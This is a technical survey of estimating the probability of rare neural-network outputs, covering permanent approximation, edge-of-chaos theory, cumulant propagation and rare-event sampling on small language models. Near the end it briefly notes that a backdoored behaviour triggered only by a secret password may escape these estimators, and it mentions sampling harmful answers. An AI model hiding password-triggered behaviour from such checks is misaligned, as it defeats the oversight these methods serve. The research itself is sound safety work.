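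Apart from some details, ARC believes it has solved the case of Gaussian vectors with a common mean μ and covariance aI + bμμ^T, where I is the identity matrix and a and b are numbers. It has no general solution for other covariance matrices. The case of half-spaces whose vectors come from a training algorithm is also unsolved, and ARC does not know whether an estimator for it would need information collected during training or only the vectors.

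## Permanents: difficulty from cancelling signs

The permanent of an n × n matrix A is

per(A) = Σ_σ A_{1,σ(1)} · A_{2,σ(2)} · … · A_{n,σ(n)},

where σ runs over all n! permutations. Each term takes one entry from every row, no two from the same column. The determinant has the same terms but gives half of them a minus sign, and it is easy to compute.

Suppose the entries are nonnegative and every row sums to 1. If one column is drawn independently for each row, with column j drawn for row i with probability A_ij, the permanent is the probability that every column is drawn exactly once. For example, take the rows (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The diagonal contributes 1/8, the three permutations that swap two columns contribute 1/32 each, and the two that move every column contribute 1/64 each, so the permanent is 1/4.

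To make this a network's firing probability, let the input x_ij be 1 if row i chose column j and 0 otherwise. Each column has a hidden unit ReLU(1 − Σ_i x_ij), which outputs 1 if no row chose that column and 0 otherwise. The usual output unit ReLU(1 − S) then fires exactly when every column was chosen. If a nonnegative matrix has rows that don't sum to 1, dividing each row by its sum divides the permanent by the product of those sums. With 30 rows and all choices equally likely, the network fires with probability 30!/30^30, about 1.3 × 10^-12.

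### A scheme for every nonnegative matrix

Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent exactly is #P-hard even if every entry is 0 or 1. The permanent of such a matrix counts the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph, which are the ways to pair each row with a different column along the graph's edges. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda nevertheless found a randomized approximation scheme in the early 2000s that works for every nonnegative matrix, so these matrices have no threshold beyond which relative-error estimation becomes hard.

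Unlike independent sets, matchings have no phase transition at any finite edge weight z > 0. Heilmann and Lieb proved that the polynomial Σ z^|M|, summed over all matchings M of a graph, has zeros only on the negative real axis. The zeros therefore cannot approach a positive z on any family of graphs, as a phase transition there would require. Perfect matchings correspond to the limit of infinite z.

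Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda's scheme starts by allowing all n² pairs of rows and columns, which gives n! matchings. It then anneals the weight λ of pairs that are not edges from 1 down to 1/n!. At the end, the matchings that use any of these pairs weigh at most 1 in total, so if the graph has a perfect matching, at least half of the weight is on the matchings to be counted.

To move between perfect matchings, the Markov chain passes through matchings that leave one row and one column unmatched. These can be exponentially more common than perfect ones, so the scheme estimates a correcting weight for each pair of unmatched row and column.

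For 0/1 matrices, the best running time was about n^7 from 2008 until a recent improvement to n^6. In a September 2026 preprint, *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent*, Chen, Guo and colleagues claim a running time of O(n³ε^-2·log^6(n/ε)), and the same bound for all nonnegative matrices if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. They learn n correcting weights instead of n² and draw starting points from a separate sampler, so the Markov chain needs no extra steps to correct for a bad start. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the logarithmic factor is about 100,000.

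### The Bethe permanent

For the permanent, the Bethe estimate that belief propagation computes has an explicit form:

bethe(A) = max over P of ∏_ij (A_ij/P_ij)^(P_ij) · (1 − P_ij)^(1−P_ij).

Here P ranges over the nonnegative matrices whose rows and columns all sum to 1, and P_ij is the estimated probability that the permutation uses entry ij. Vontobel (2011), in *The Bethe Permanent of a Non-Negative Matrix*, showed that the logarithm of the product is concave in P and that belief propagation finds the maximum efficiently. Competing solutions therefore do not make the estimate unreliable, as they did for the hard-core model at degree 6.

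The Bethe permanent never exceeds the true one. Anari and Rezaei (2018) proved in *A Tight Analysis of Bethe Approximation for Permanent* that it is too small by a factor of at most 2^(n/2). For a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, the permanent is 2 and the product equals 1 for every P, so the Bethe permanent is 1. A block-diagonal matrix with n/2 such blocks therefore has permanent 2^(n/2) and Bethe permanent 1, so the bound is tight.

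Typical errors can be much smaller than the guarantee allows. For the uniform 30 × 30 matrix, the estimate is about 8 times too small, while the guarantee allows a factor of 32,768. In the 3 × 3 example, the maximum lies at the identity matrix, and the estimate is 1/8, half the true value. Anari and Rezaei also proved that halving the exponent 1 − P_ij gives an upper bound, as Chertkov and Yedidia had conjectured. This bound is 0.319 for the 3 × 3 example.

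Presuming independence is another option. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a row-sum estimate that treats the columns σ(1), …, σ(n) as independent:

(n!/n^n) · (product of the row sums).

For the 3 × 3 example this gives 2/9, closer than the Bethe permanent. For the identity matrix it also gives n!/n^n, although the true permanent is 1. If all rows and columns sum to 1, the permanent is at least n!/n^n by the van der Waerden inequality and at most 1 because it is a probability, so the estimate is too small by at most a factor of e^n. Linial, Samorodnitsky and Wigderson used this to give the first deterministic algorithm that approximates the permanent within a factor of e^n. The algorithm rescales the rows and columns of an arbitrary matrix until they all sum to 1.

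### Deterministic algorithms in 2026

For years, the best approximation factor known for a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm was 2^(n/2), or (√2)^n. In August 2026, *Beyond the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent* (Anari, 2026) and *Structural Corrections to the Bethe Approximation of the Permanent* (Narang and Perkins, 2026) independently reduced the base to slightly below √2. Narang and Perkins correct the Bethe estimate for nearly isolated 2 × 2 blocks.

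A month later Dong and Jain (2026), in *A Deterministic (1+ε)^n Approximation for the Permanent of a Nonnegative Matrix*, claimed a factor of (1+ε)^n for every fixed ε between 0 and 1. They work with the sum over all matchings, including partial ones, which is easier to estimate than the permanent. Multiplying rows and columns by constants multiplies the weight of every perfect matching by the same known factor, but changes the weights of partial matchings by different factors. Dong and Jain choose the constants so that every row and column is matched with the same probability t, just below 1.

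With t = 0.99, the resulting formula determines ln per(A) to within about 0.057n, and the total weight at any row or column is at most t/(1−t)² = 9,900, however large the matrix is. Because of this bound, Barvinok's interpolation method can estimate the sum in polynomial time.

The stated running time is n^(O(ε^-2·log³(2/ε))). At ε = 0.1, the expression in the exponent is about 2,700 before the unknown constant, and for n = 100 the guaranteed factor is still about 14,000, so the theorem is far from giving a practical algorithm. Dong and Jain report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a version of the theorem after they gave it an unpublished draft containing a key inequality. They then strengthened and simplified the proof themselves.

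Kudria, Luo and Majid (2026), in *Subexponential Approximation of the Permanent in Deterministic Polynomial Time*, independently claim an approximation factor of exp(O(n·(log log n)²/log n)), which is eventually smaller than c^n for every c > 1. Both September results are preprints, but having two separate proofs of nearly the same statement makes an error in the conclusion less likely.

Finding a deterministic approximation scheme remains an open problem. For the hard-core model, disjoint copies of the graph turned a rough estimate into a precise one, and copying also works here if the rough estimate is good enough. Using k copies shrinks an approximation factor of exp(n^0.99) to exp(n^0.99/k^0.01), so polynomially many copies are enough. Kudria and colleagues' factor has only a logarithm in the denominator of its exponent, and shrinking it to a constant would take exponentially many copies.

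### One negative entry

The permanent of a matrix with negative entries can be positive, negative or zero, and any estimate with relative error below 100 per cent must have the right sign. Approximating the permanent of such matrices is #P-hard, as hard as exact counting. *A Linear-Optical Proof that the Permanent is #P-Hard* (Aaronson, 2011) derives the hardness of exact computation from quantum optics, and its method also shows that approximation is hard. *New Hardness Results for the Permanent Using Linear Optics* (Grier and Schaeffer, 2016) extends both results to real orthogonal matrices.

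A single negative entry is enough. Let A be a 0/1 matrix, and let A′ be the matrix left after deleting its first row and first column. Reorder the columns, if necessary, so that the top-left entry is 1 and per(A′) is positive. A matching algorithm can do this quickly, or show that per(A) = 0. Subtracting x from the top-left entry changes the permanent to

per(A) − x·per(A′).

The sign changes at x = per(A)/per(A′). An approximator gives the sign for any x, so we can find the crossing point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The point is a fraction with denominator at most (n−1)!, so for n = 30 a little over 300 halvings determine it exactly. The same procedure on A′ gives the next ratio, and the product of all the ratios is the exact permanent of A.

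The method works for other whole numbers too. Multiplying the 3 × 3 example by 4 gives the rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), with permanent 16. The first crossing is at 16/5, the second is at 5/2, and the remaining entry is 2. Their product is 16/5 · 5/2 · 2 = 16, which is the permanent.

Near the crossing point, two large quantities almost cancel. At x = 3.19 the top-left entry is −1.19 and the permanent is 6 − 5.95 = 0.05. Estimating 6 and 5.95 separately to within 1 per cent allows an error of about 0.06 in each, which is larger than the difference.

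A network can have the same difficulty. Let each row choose a column with probability proportional to the absolute value of the entry, and replace the output unit with

ReLU(1 − S − x_11) − ReLU(x_11 − S).

If the choices include every column, the output is −1 when the choice for row 1 is column 1 and +1 otherwise. If they miss a column, the output is 0. At x = 3.19 the output is +1 with probability 0.1176 and −1 with probability 0.1166, so its average is about 0.001. For larger matrices both probabilities may be tiny, but each is the permanent of a nonnegative matrix times a known factor. The randomized scheme therefore estimates either one on every input, and only their difference is hard to estimate.

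This hardness is stronger than that of the hard-core model above λ_c, and it does not depend on distant vertices influencing each other or on a Markov chain getting stuck between phases. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that an efficient algorithm for NP problems would also let us efficiently approximate any sum of easily computed nonnegative terms, including the hard-core partition function above λ_c. No such result is known for sums with mixed signs.

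Neural networks usually have both positive and negative weights, so a network's average output is typically a difference of two positive sums. The probability of a rare output is a sum of nonnegative terms, but other formulas for it can include negative ones. For example, triangles contribute negative terms to the even-subset formula for the antiferromagnetic Ising model.

### Positive semidefinite matrices

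A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors. Its permanent is never negative, even if some entries are, but it can still be hard to approximate. Ebrahimnejad, Nagda and Oveis Gharan (2024) proved in *On approximability of the Permanent of PSD matrices* that approximating it within a factor of e^((γ−ε)n) is NP-hard for every ε > 0, where n is the number of rows and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. *Optimal e^((γ+o(1))n)-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2026) gives an algorithm with an approximation factor of e^((γ+o(1))n). The sharp threshold is therefore in the allowed error, at a factor of about 1.78 per row.

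Christiano and colleagues chose these matrices as an open test case for heuristic estimators. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other give a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere. Its permanent is 1 + 3/4 − 1/4 = 3/2, where the last term comes from the two permutations that move every column. An estimator that has computed only the terms for those two permutations would return −1/4, although there is a short proof that the permanent cannot be negative. Returning zero instead would assume that the remaining terms exactly cancel these two. Christiano and colleagues knew of a better estimate only for special sets of permutations.

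### Random signs

If every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the permanent averages zero. Its average square is n!, because the products for two different permutations are uncorrelated. A typical permanent therefore has size about √(n!). For n = 20 this is 1.6 × 10^9, although the permanent is a sum of 2.4 × 10^18 terms of size 1.

Random sampling cannot detect a remainder this small. The average of the product over N random permutations estimates per(A)/n! with an error of about 1/√N. For n = 20 the true value is typically around 6 × 10^-10, so getting the error below it takes more draws than there are permutations.

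ARC claims that an extension of its polynomial projection method, also not yet published as a paper, matches sampling for these matrices. As with the half-spaces, always answering zero can already match sampling. For per(A)/n!, answering zero has an expected squared error of 1/n!, which is lower than the error of sampling with fewer than about n! draws. ARC's algorithm may do much better than that, but the claim alone does not imply that it can determine even the sign of the permanent.

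Small relative error is a far stronger goal, and no one has proved that it is hard to achieve for typical matrices. Aaronson and Arkhipov conjectured that approximating the permanent this closely is #P-hard for most matrices with independent complex Gaussian entries. The known general methods take exponential time. For example, *Approximating permanents and hafnians* (2016) cites a randomized algorithm that reaches a suitably defined relative error in time O(3^(n/2)·ε^-2).

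An estimator tuned to random signs can also fail on matrices with no negative entries. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* combines the row-sum estimate with similar estimates from the column sums and the sum of all entries, using the weights that minimize average squared error over Gaussian matrices. For a matrix of odd size with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the combination is negative. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the estimate from the sum of all entries avoids this, but loses the guarantees about average error.

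Cancellation weakens if the signs are biased. If the entries are independent with mean m and variance v, the permanent has mean n!·m^n, and its variance divided by the square of that mean tends to e^(v/m²) − 1 as n grows. If 99 per cent of the entries are +1 and the rest −1, m is 0.98 and the formula n!·m^n is typically off by about 20 per cent. For n = 1,000, the permanent is about 1.7 × 10^-9 of n!, which is too small to estimate by sampling but easy to estimate with the formula.

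At m = 0.5 the same ratio is about 19, so the formula is no longer reliable. *Approximating the Permanent of a Random Matrix with Vanishing Mean* (2017) studies means that shrink to zero as n grows and calls the obstacle an "interference barrier". Anari and Rezaei list this paper's result among those that reach small relative error in slightly more than polynomial time.

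## Width, depth and weight variance as control parameters

In the hard-core model, the activity λ separates the instances that are always easy from those that can be NP-hard. The width, depth or weight variance of a randomly initialized network could in principle play the same role. The ratio of depth to width affects how accurate the best known estimators are. The weight variance has a sharp critical value at which nearby inputs switch from converging to separating as they pass through the layers.

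### Depth over width

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks with L hidden layers of n units each and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. Given the weights of one such network, they estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, carries estimates of the activations' cumulants up to order K from layer to layer and never runs the network on an input. They prove that for fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the mean squared error falls like 1/n^K as the width grows. For varying depth, they conjecture that it is at most

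c_K · (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. The error here is a fraction of the variance of a single run, so sampling with N inputs has error 1/N at every depth.

The evidence for the conjecture is a heuristic analysis and measurements on ReLU networks of width 256 with up to 12 hidden layers. At the larger depths, the error grew roughly like L^K, so doubling the depth roughly doubles the error for K = 1 and multiplies it by about 16 for K = 4. The largest depth-to-width ratio L/n tested is about 0.05, so the measurements give little information about networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

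If the conjecture is right, whether the method beats sampling also depends on depth. Raising K by one multiplies the running time by about n and, ignoring constants, divides the error by n/L, whereas sampling with n times as many inputs divides the error by n. Each increase in K therefore loses a factor of L relative to sampling. The experiments at width 256 fit this pattern. The fastest versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with 4, but with 8 they did worse than sampling at K = 4.

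If the depth grows in proportion to the width, for example L = n/10, each further order divides the error by only 10. With n = 1,000 and all constants set to 1, reaching an error of 10^-4 takes K = 4 and about 10^17 operations, while sampling takes 10,000 runs, or about 10^12 operations. At L = n the bound no longer falls with K, but this is not a threshold like λ_c, because nobody knows how the constants c_K behave.

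ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists as open the case where depth grows linearly with width. Wu and colleagues also leave open the case where width is fixed and the error tolerance goes to zero. At small widths, raising K can make their estimates worse. They believe a method without sampling could have error that does not grow with depth, but they have not found one.

Contestants in ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 predict a network's average activations from its weights, and some entries work with networks of 32 layers. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, adjusts cumulant propagation to keep it stable at that depth. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, carries means, second moments and part of the third cumulants through all 32 layers, and uses a learned rule instead of an exact formula for the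 rest. Both are contest write-ups produced with the help of AI models, not peer-reviewed papers. Henry and Pepper both treat the difficulty at large depth as a fault in the method that can be repaired.

### Order and chaos

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, described the transition in the weight variance. Let the weights have variance σ_w²/n, let the biases have variance σ_b², and let φ be the activation function. Once the activations of one layer are given, each unit in the next layer receives a sum of independent Gaussians. Its input is therefore Gaussian too, and its variance depends only on the average squared activation. In a very wide layer that average equals its expectation, so the variance q changes from one layer to the next by the rule

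q → σ_w² · E[φ(√q·z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian. In the simulations by Poole and colleagues, with tanh as the activation function, q often came close to its fixed point q* within four layers.

Now take two inputs, and let c be the correlation between the signals they produce in a layer. With q at its fixed point, the rule for c is

c → (σ_w² · E[φ(u_1)·φ(u_2)] + σ_b²)/q*,

where u_1 and u_2 are Gaussians with variance q* and correlation c. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point. The slope of the rule at that point is

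χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q*·z)²].

If χ is below 1, the correlation between any two inputs rises to 1 with depth, and physicists call the network ordered. If χ is above 1, the correlation settles at a lower value c*, and the network is chaotic. The number χ is also the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small change in its input. For tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.111, the transition is at σ_w² = 2.025, and Wu and colleagues tested their method on tanh at these values.

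In an ordered network, the distance of c from 1 is eventually multiplied by χ at each layer, so it falls by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers. This depth is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, about 100 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. In experiments on two image datasets, *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) found that networks were trainable only if they were not much deeper than this scale. This is because χ also governs the gradients used in training, which vanish with depth in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Engineers therefore have a reason to start training near χ = 1.

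At the transition itself, the correlation approaches 1 at a slower, algebraic rate, as *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains. ReLU networks with weight variance 2/n and no biases are an example, and their rule has an explicit form:

c → (√(1−c²) + c·(π − arccos c))/π.

The map from one layer's correlation c to the next layer's has a slope of exactly 1 at c = 1. Two inputs that start uncorrelated have correlations of 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after the first four layers, and about 0.996 after 100 layers.

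All of this describes very wide networks. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) studies how the transition moves when the width is finite.

### Two slope tests

The threshold λ_c comes from the same kind of test, which uses the slope of a repeatedly applied function at its fixed point to determine whether small differences die out. Here the function is the tree recursion f, and small errors shrink on their way to the root if the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 1.

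The differences in the two settings are unrelated. On the tree, they are between two settings of distant vertices, and if they die out, a calculation on the vertex's neighbourhood is enough, which Weitz's algorithm relies on. In the network, they are between two inputs, so the output barely depends on the input if they die out. Above λ_c, distant parts of the tree remain dependent on one another, while in a chaotic network the outputs for different inputs become less dependent.

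At λ_c the slope of f is −1 and the odds begin to alternate between two values, whereas at the edge of chaos the slope is +1 and a new fixed point branches off from the old one. The ferromagnetic Ising model's tree transition resembles the edge of chaos, and Jerrum and Sinclair's algorithm works on both sides of that transition.

| Control parameter | What changes at the critical value | Known effect on estimation |
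|---|---|---|
| Activity λ, hard-core model | Distant vertices begin to influence a given vertex | Efficient below λ_c, NP-hard above |
| Weight B > 1, Ising ferromagnet without a field | Distant spins begin to influence a given spin | Efficient on both sides |
| Depth over width, random network | No critical value known | The error of one method is conjectured to grow like (L/n)^K |
| Slope χ, random network | Nearby inputs begin to separate | No hardness result found |

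Weitz's threshold holds for every graph of maximum degree Δ, whereas the calculation of χ covers only typical random weights in a wide network.

Weight variance cannot control how difficult estimation is for ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying every weight in such a network by a positive number s multiplies the output by s^(L+1), because there are L+1 weight matrices. An estimator can divide this factor out, so its relative error is the same at every weight variance. Scaling the weights does change how often an output exceeds a fixed limit such as 3, but dividing the limit by s^(L+1) would have the same effect.

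### Nearly independent outputs

The correlation rule fixes the inputs and averages over random weights. An estimator faces the reverse situation, with one set of weights and an average over inputs. A short identity connects the two. Let M(x) be one output of the network and A its average over inputs. Then, averaging over the weights,

E[A²] = the average of E[M(x)·M(x′)] over pairs of independent inputs x and x′.

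The correlation between the outputs for two independent inputs therefore equals the typical squared size of A divided by the mean square of the output. For wide ReLU networks, this ratio is about 0.68 with 4 hidden layers and about 0.996 with 100. At 100 layers, a single run on a random input typically gives A to within about 6 per cent. A is easy to estimate by sampling in very deep ReLU networks of this kind because they give almost the same output for every input.

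If the correlation falls to zero instead, A is small and most of the output cancels in the average. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) determined which activation functions have this effect in networks without biases, with inputs of equal length and weights scaled to keep the variance of every layer at 1. The outputs for different inputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero under a standard Gaussian. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so it meets them once that constant is subtracted.

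Their proof expands the activation function σ in Hermite polynomials, with coefficients a_0, a_1, a_2 and so on. The rule for the correlation k then becomes

C(k) = (a_0² + a_1²·k + 2!·a_2²·k² + 3!·a_3²·k³ + …)/E[σ²].

The coefficient a_0 is the Gaussian mean of σ, so C(0) = 0 exactly when that mean is zero. Because no coefficient is negative, C curves upwards between 0 and 1. If C(0) = 0, then C(k) < k between 0 and 1, and applying C repeatedly brings k down to 0. The slope at k = 1 must also exceed 1, so all networks with C(0) = 0 are chaotic.

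For shifted ReLU, the slope is 0.73 at k = 0 and 1.47 at k = 1. Two inputs with correlation 0.5 have correlation 0.05 after ten layers, whereas under ordinary ReLU their correlation would reach 0.90.

If the outputs were exactly independent across inputs, it would be simple to estimate an average from the network's structure. For N equally likely inputs, the average output would be of order 1/√N, and an estimate of zero would be more accurate than the average of any sample of fewer than about N draws. The fraction of inputs with an output above some limit would be close to the Gaussian tail probability, as long as the expected number of such inputs was large. The same formula would work for nearly every network, whatever its weights.

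Real networks fall short of this because, as Dunbar and Aaronson note, dependence of order 1/n remains at width n, which is enough to matter for rare outputs. The variance of an output unit over the inputs depends on the squared length of its row of weights, which typically varies by about 9 per cent between networks of width 256. For an output seven standard deviations from the mean, with probability about 10^-12, a 9 per cent difference in variance changes the probability by a factor of about ten. An estimator that computes the row length from the weights removes this error.

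Dunbar and Aaronson wanted to find a neural-network version of ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture. The original conjecture concerns a property that hardly any random reversible circuits have. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a short explanation that an efficient verifier accepts, while the verifier accepts no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, there may be circuits whose rare behaviour has no checkable explanation. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true.

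The property in their version is that none of the 2^n inputs with entries ±1 makes all n outputs negative. As stated, this does not seem rare. Each input makes all the outputs negative with probability 2^-n, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs are close enough to independent, about 1/e, or 37 per cent, of networks have no such input. A verifier that accepts all of these networks cannot reject 99 per cent of all networks. Changing the property to require that no input makes the first n/2 outputs all negative would repair the definition, since the expected number of such inputs would then be 2^(n/2) and finding none would be extremely unlikely.

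The theorem also relies on an expansion in 1/n whose higher-order terms Dunbar and Aaronson assume to be small. For the dependence to be exponentially small in the depth, the width generally has to grow exponentially with the depth. A 2025 theorem gives exponentially small dependence for random reversible circuits of polynomial size.

### When a method fails and when a problem is hard

A search of arXiv found no theorem, for any depth, width or weight variance, showing that the average output of a random network is hard to estimate. As with λ_c, such a theorem would have to concern small relative error, because sampling gives small additive error at any depth, in both the ordered and chaotic phases.

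The failures of cumulant propagation do not show that such a threshold exists. In some of Wu and colleagues' tests on narrow, deep networks, its error was more than 10 times that of a single run of the network. The method therefore failed on a problem where a better estimate was easy to get. The series in λ for K_{3,3} likewise failed at activities that Weitz's algorithm handles easily.

The known hard instances also show that the ratio of depth to width, L/n, does not determine hardness for networks in general. The edge-checking network has one hidden layer and an output unit, and its width grows with the graph, so L/n tends to zero. Yet estimating its firing probability with small relative error is NP-hard for some graphs of degree 6 with fair coins. On random weights, cumulant propagation did best with two hidden layers. The difference comes from the pattern of the weights, which neither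 L/n nor σ_w describes.

Sly's reduction does not carry over directly to random weights, because it encodes a MAX-CUT problem in the choice of edges, and independent Gaussian weights cannot be chosen. Proving hardness for typical instances requires a different argument, such as the one Aaronson and Arkhipov hope to find for permanents of Gaussian matrices. Chaotic networks are a natural place to look for hardness because their average output, like the permanent of a random ±1 matrix, is a small remainder after most of the terms cancel.

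## Trained and adversarial networks

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The resulting weights are not independent Gaussians, so the results on cumulant propagation in wide random networks do not carry over to them. They are also not chosen to encode a hard problem, unlike the instances in Sly's reduction. No known theorem establishes whether the rare outputs of trained networks are easy or hard to estimate. The evidence so far consists of experiments on language models and a conjecture from ARC.

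### Four estimators on small transformers

Wu and Hilton ran the first experiments on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The three models had 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a score called a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The inputs came from eight distributions that draw each token independently, such as random hexadecimal characters, English words, or capital letters after "He screamed:".

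For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton chose up to 256 target tokens that the model outputs with probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They measured these probabilities with 2^32 random inputs and then gave each estimation method about 2^16 (65,536) model runs. The measurements are rough for the rarest tokens. A token with probability 10^-9 appears about four times in 2^32 draws, so its measured probability is typically off by about half its true value.

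The target event resembles ARC's half-space problem. Each logit is the dot product of the model's final activation, a vector of 512 numbers, with a fixed vector for that token. The event occurs when the target token's logit exceeds that of each of the 48,261 other tokens, and each comparison restricts the activation to one side of a plane. Here, however, the planes come from training, and the activations need not be Gaussian.

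Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that favours the target and corrects for the bias:

P = average over x drawn from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · [the output is the target],

where p is the original distribution and the bracket is 1 or 0. For example, 20 fair coins all land "on" with probability 2^-20, about 9.5 × 10^-7. If we bias each coin to land on with probability 0.9, the event happens in 12 per cent of draws, and each occurrence has weight (0.5/0.9)^20, about 7.8 × 10^-6. The product is again 9.5 × 10^-7, and a few hundred draws are enough to estimate it.

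Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the token positions independent and multiplies each token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is the average amount by which that token raises the target's logit and T is a temperature. The method misses effects that depend on several tokens at once, such as a target that has the highest logit only if the last two tokens are equal.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can capture such effects. It samples from

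q(x) = p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z,

where M_t(x) is the target's logit. Its Markov chain changes one token at a time, like Glauber dynamics, and uses gradients to propose promising replacements. Z is a partition function over token sequences, and the method estimates it from the same samples, because 1/Z is the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) under q.

The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary random inputs and estimates the target's probability from that distribution's tail. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

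Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) changes coordinates so that the components of the activation are uncorrelated, then splits each activation into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. It assumes that a and b are independent and combines every a with every b, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For a fixed b, the values of a that produce the target form an interval, so sorting the a values lets the method count successful pairs quickly. If a and b contribute equally to an event of probability 10^-8, about 10,000 runs are enough to detect it, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. If only one of them matters, QLD is no better than direct sampling.

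The table gives Wu and Hilton's loss averaged over the eight distributions. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, and lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

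Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate on average than both extrapolation methods. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors in the logarithm of the estimate. For the 4-layer model, these correspond to estimates that are typically off by a factor of 14 for the constant guess, 9 for QLD and 5 for MHIS. With many more samples, QLD's loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance-sampling methods, so its remaining error comes mainly from the presumption of independence.

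The averages hide large differences between distributions. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one type of structured prompt and 2.08 on hexadecimal strings, where a constant guess had a loss of 2.48. On Spanish tokens, QLD beat MHIS at all three model sizes.

The scores also depend on a correction that would not be available in practice. Several methods often returned zero, which has infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b and fitted the constants to the known probabilities of the other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a user would not have these probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates.

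Parulekar and Liu also add an estimator that works on activations instead of inputs. It splits the rare event into a sequence of thresholds on the target's score and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing each one, much as the counting algorithms multiply the probabilities of single vertices. At each threshold it discards the activations that fail, copies those that pass and moves the copies at random. If half pass each time, an event of probability 10^-9 takes about 30 thresholds.

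When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied with it on the 2-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD could do better, because it tends to overestimate. The ranking of these two methods therefore depends on the loss, although Wu and Hilton's own methods had the same average order under both losses they tried. The new estimator also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so an error in the tail of that distribution biases the estimate no matter how long the method runs.

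### Rare outputs in longer texts

A model can also produce a rare output by chance from an ordinary prompt, because deployed language models usually choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities. For some queries, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found harmful answers only after 10,000 or more samples.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, gave a small model trained on children's stories a fixed prompt and estimated how often its 100-token continuations have an extreme score φ. One of the scores was a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand the text. They sampled from the tilted distribution

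p(x) · e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where λ is the strength of the bias, not the activity of the hard-core model. Here ln Z(λ) is the sum of the cumulant series for −λφ.

Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain cuts a continuation at some point, regenerates the rest with the model, and accepts or rejects the result. They increased the bias in ten steps and combined all the samples to recover the original distribution. With roughly as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method reached densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. The distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, so the mean and variance alone would not predict their tails. In the far tail, some estimates changed by nearly their full size when the chains ran twice as long, and the researchers expect only the order of magnitude to be right there.

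Some of the rare texts differed from anything in the training data. In one continuation, the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times in a character's name, which made the text score as very hard to read. The model still assigned this continuation a high probability.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities without a biased model. The method generates many continuations at once, pauses at intervals, and sorts the unfinished texts into bins by how likely they seem to lead to the rare output, judged from the model's internal activations. It copies texts in promising bins and splits each text's weight among its copies. Suppose there are 1,000 texts of weight 1/1,000, and only one falls in the most promising bin. If the method replaces it with 100 copies, each has weight 10^-5. If five of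 the copies end in the rare output, they add 5 × 10^-5 to the estimate.

The estimate is unbiased however the texts are sorted into bins, but its variance depends on whether the bins identify the right texts. Dorman and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, because it must first replace a property that is almost always absent with a score that varies smoothly. A behaviour that only a secret password triggers may not provide such a score, because an input with most of the password's characters correct looks as harmless as any other.

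### The matching sampling principle

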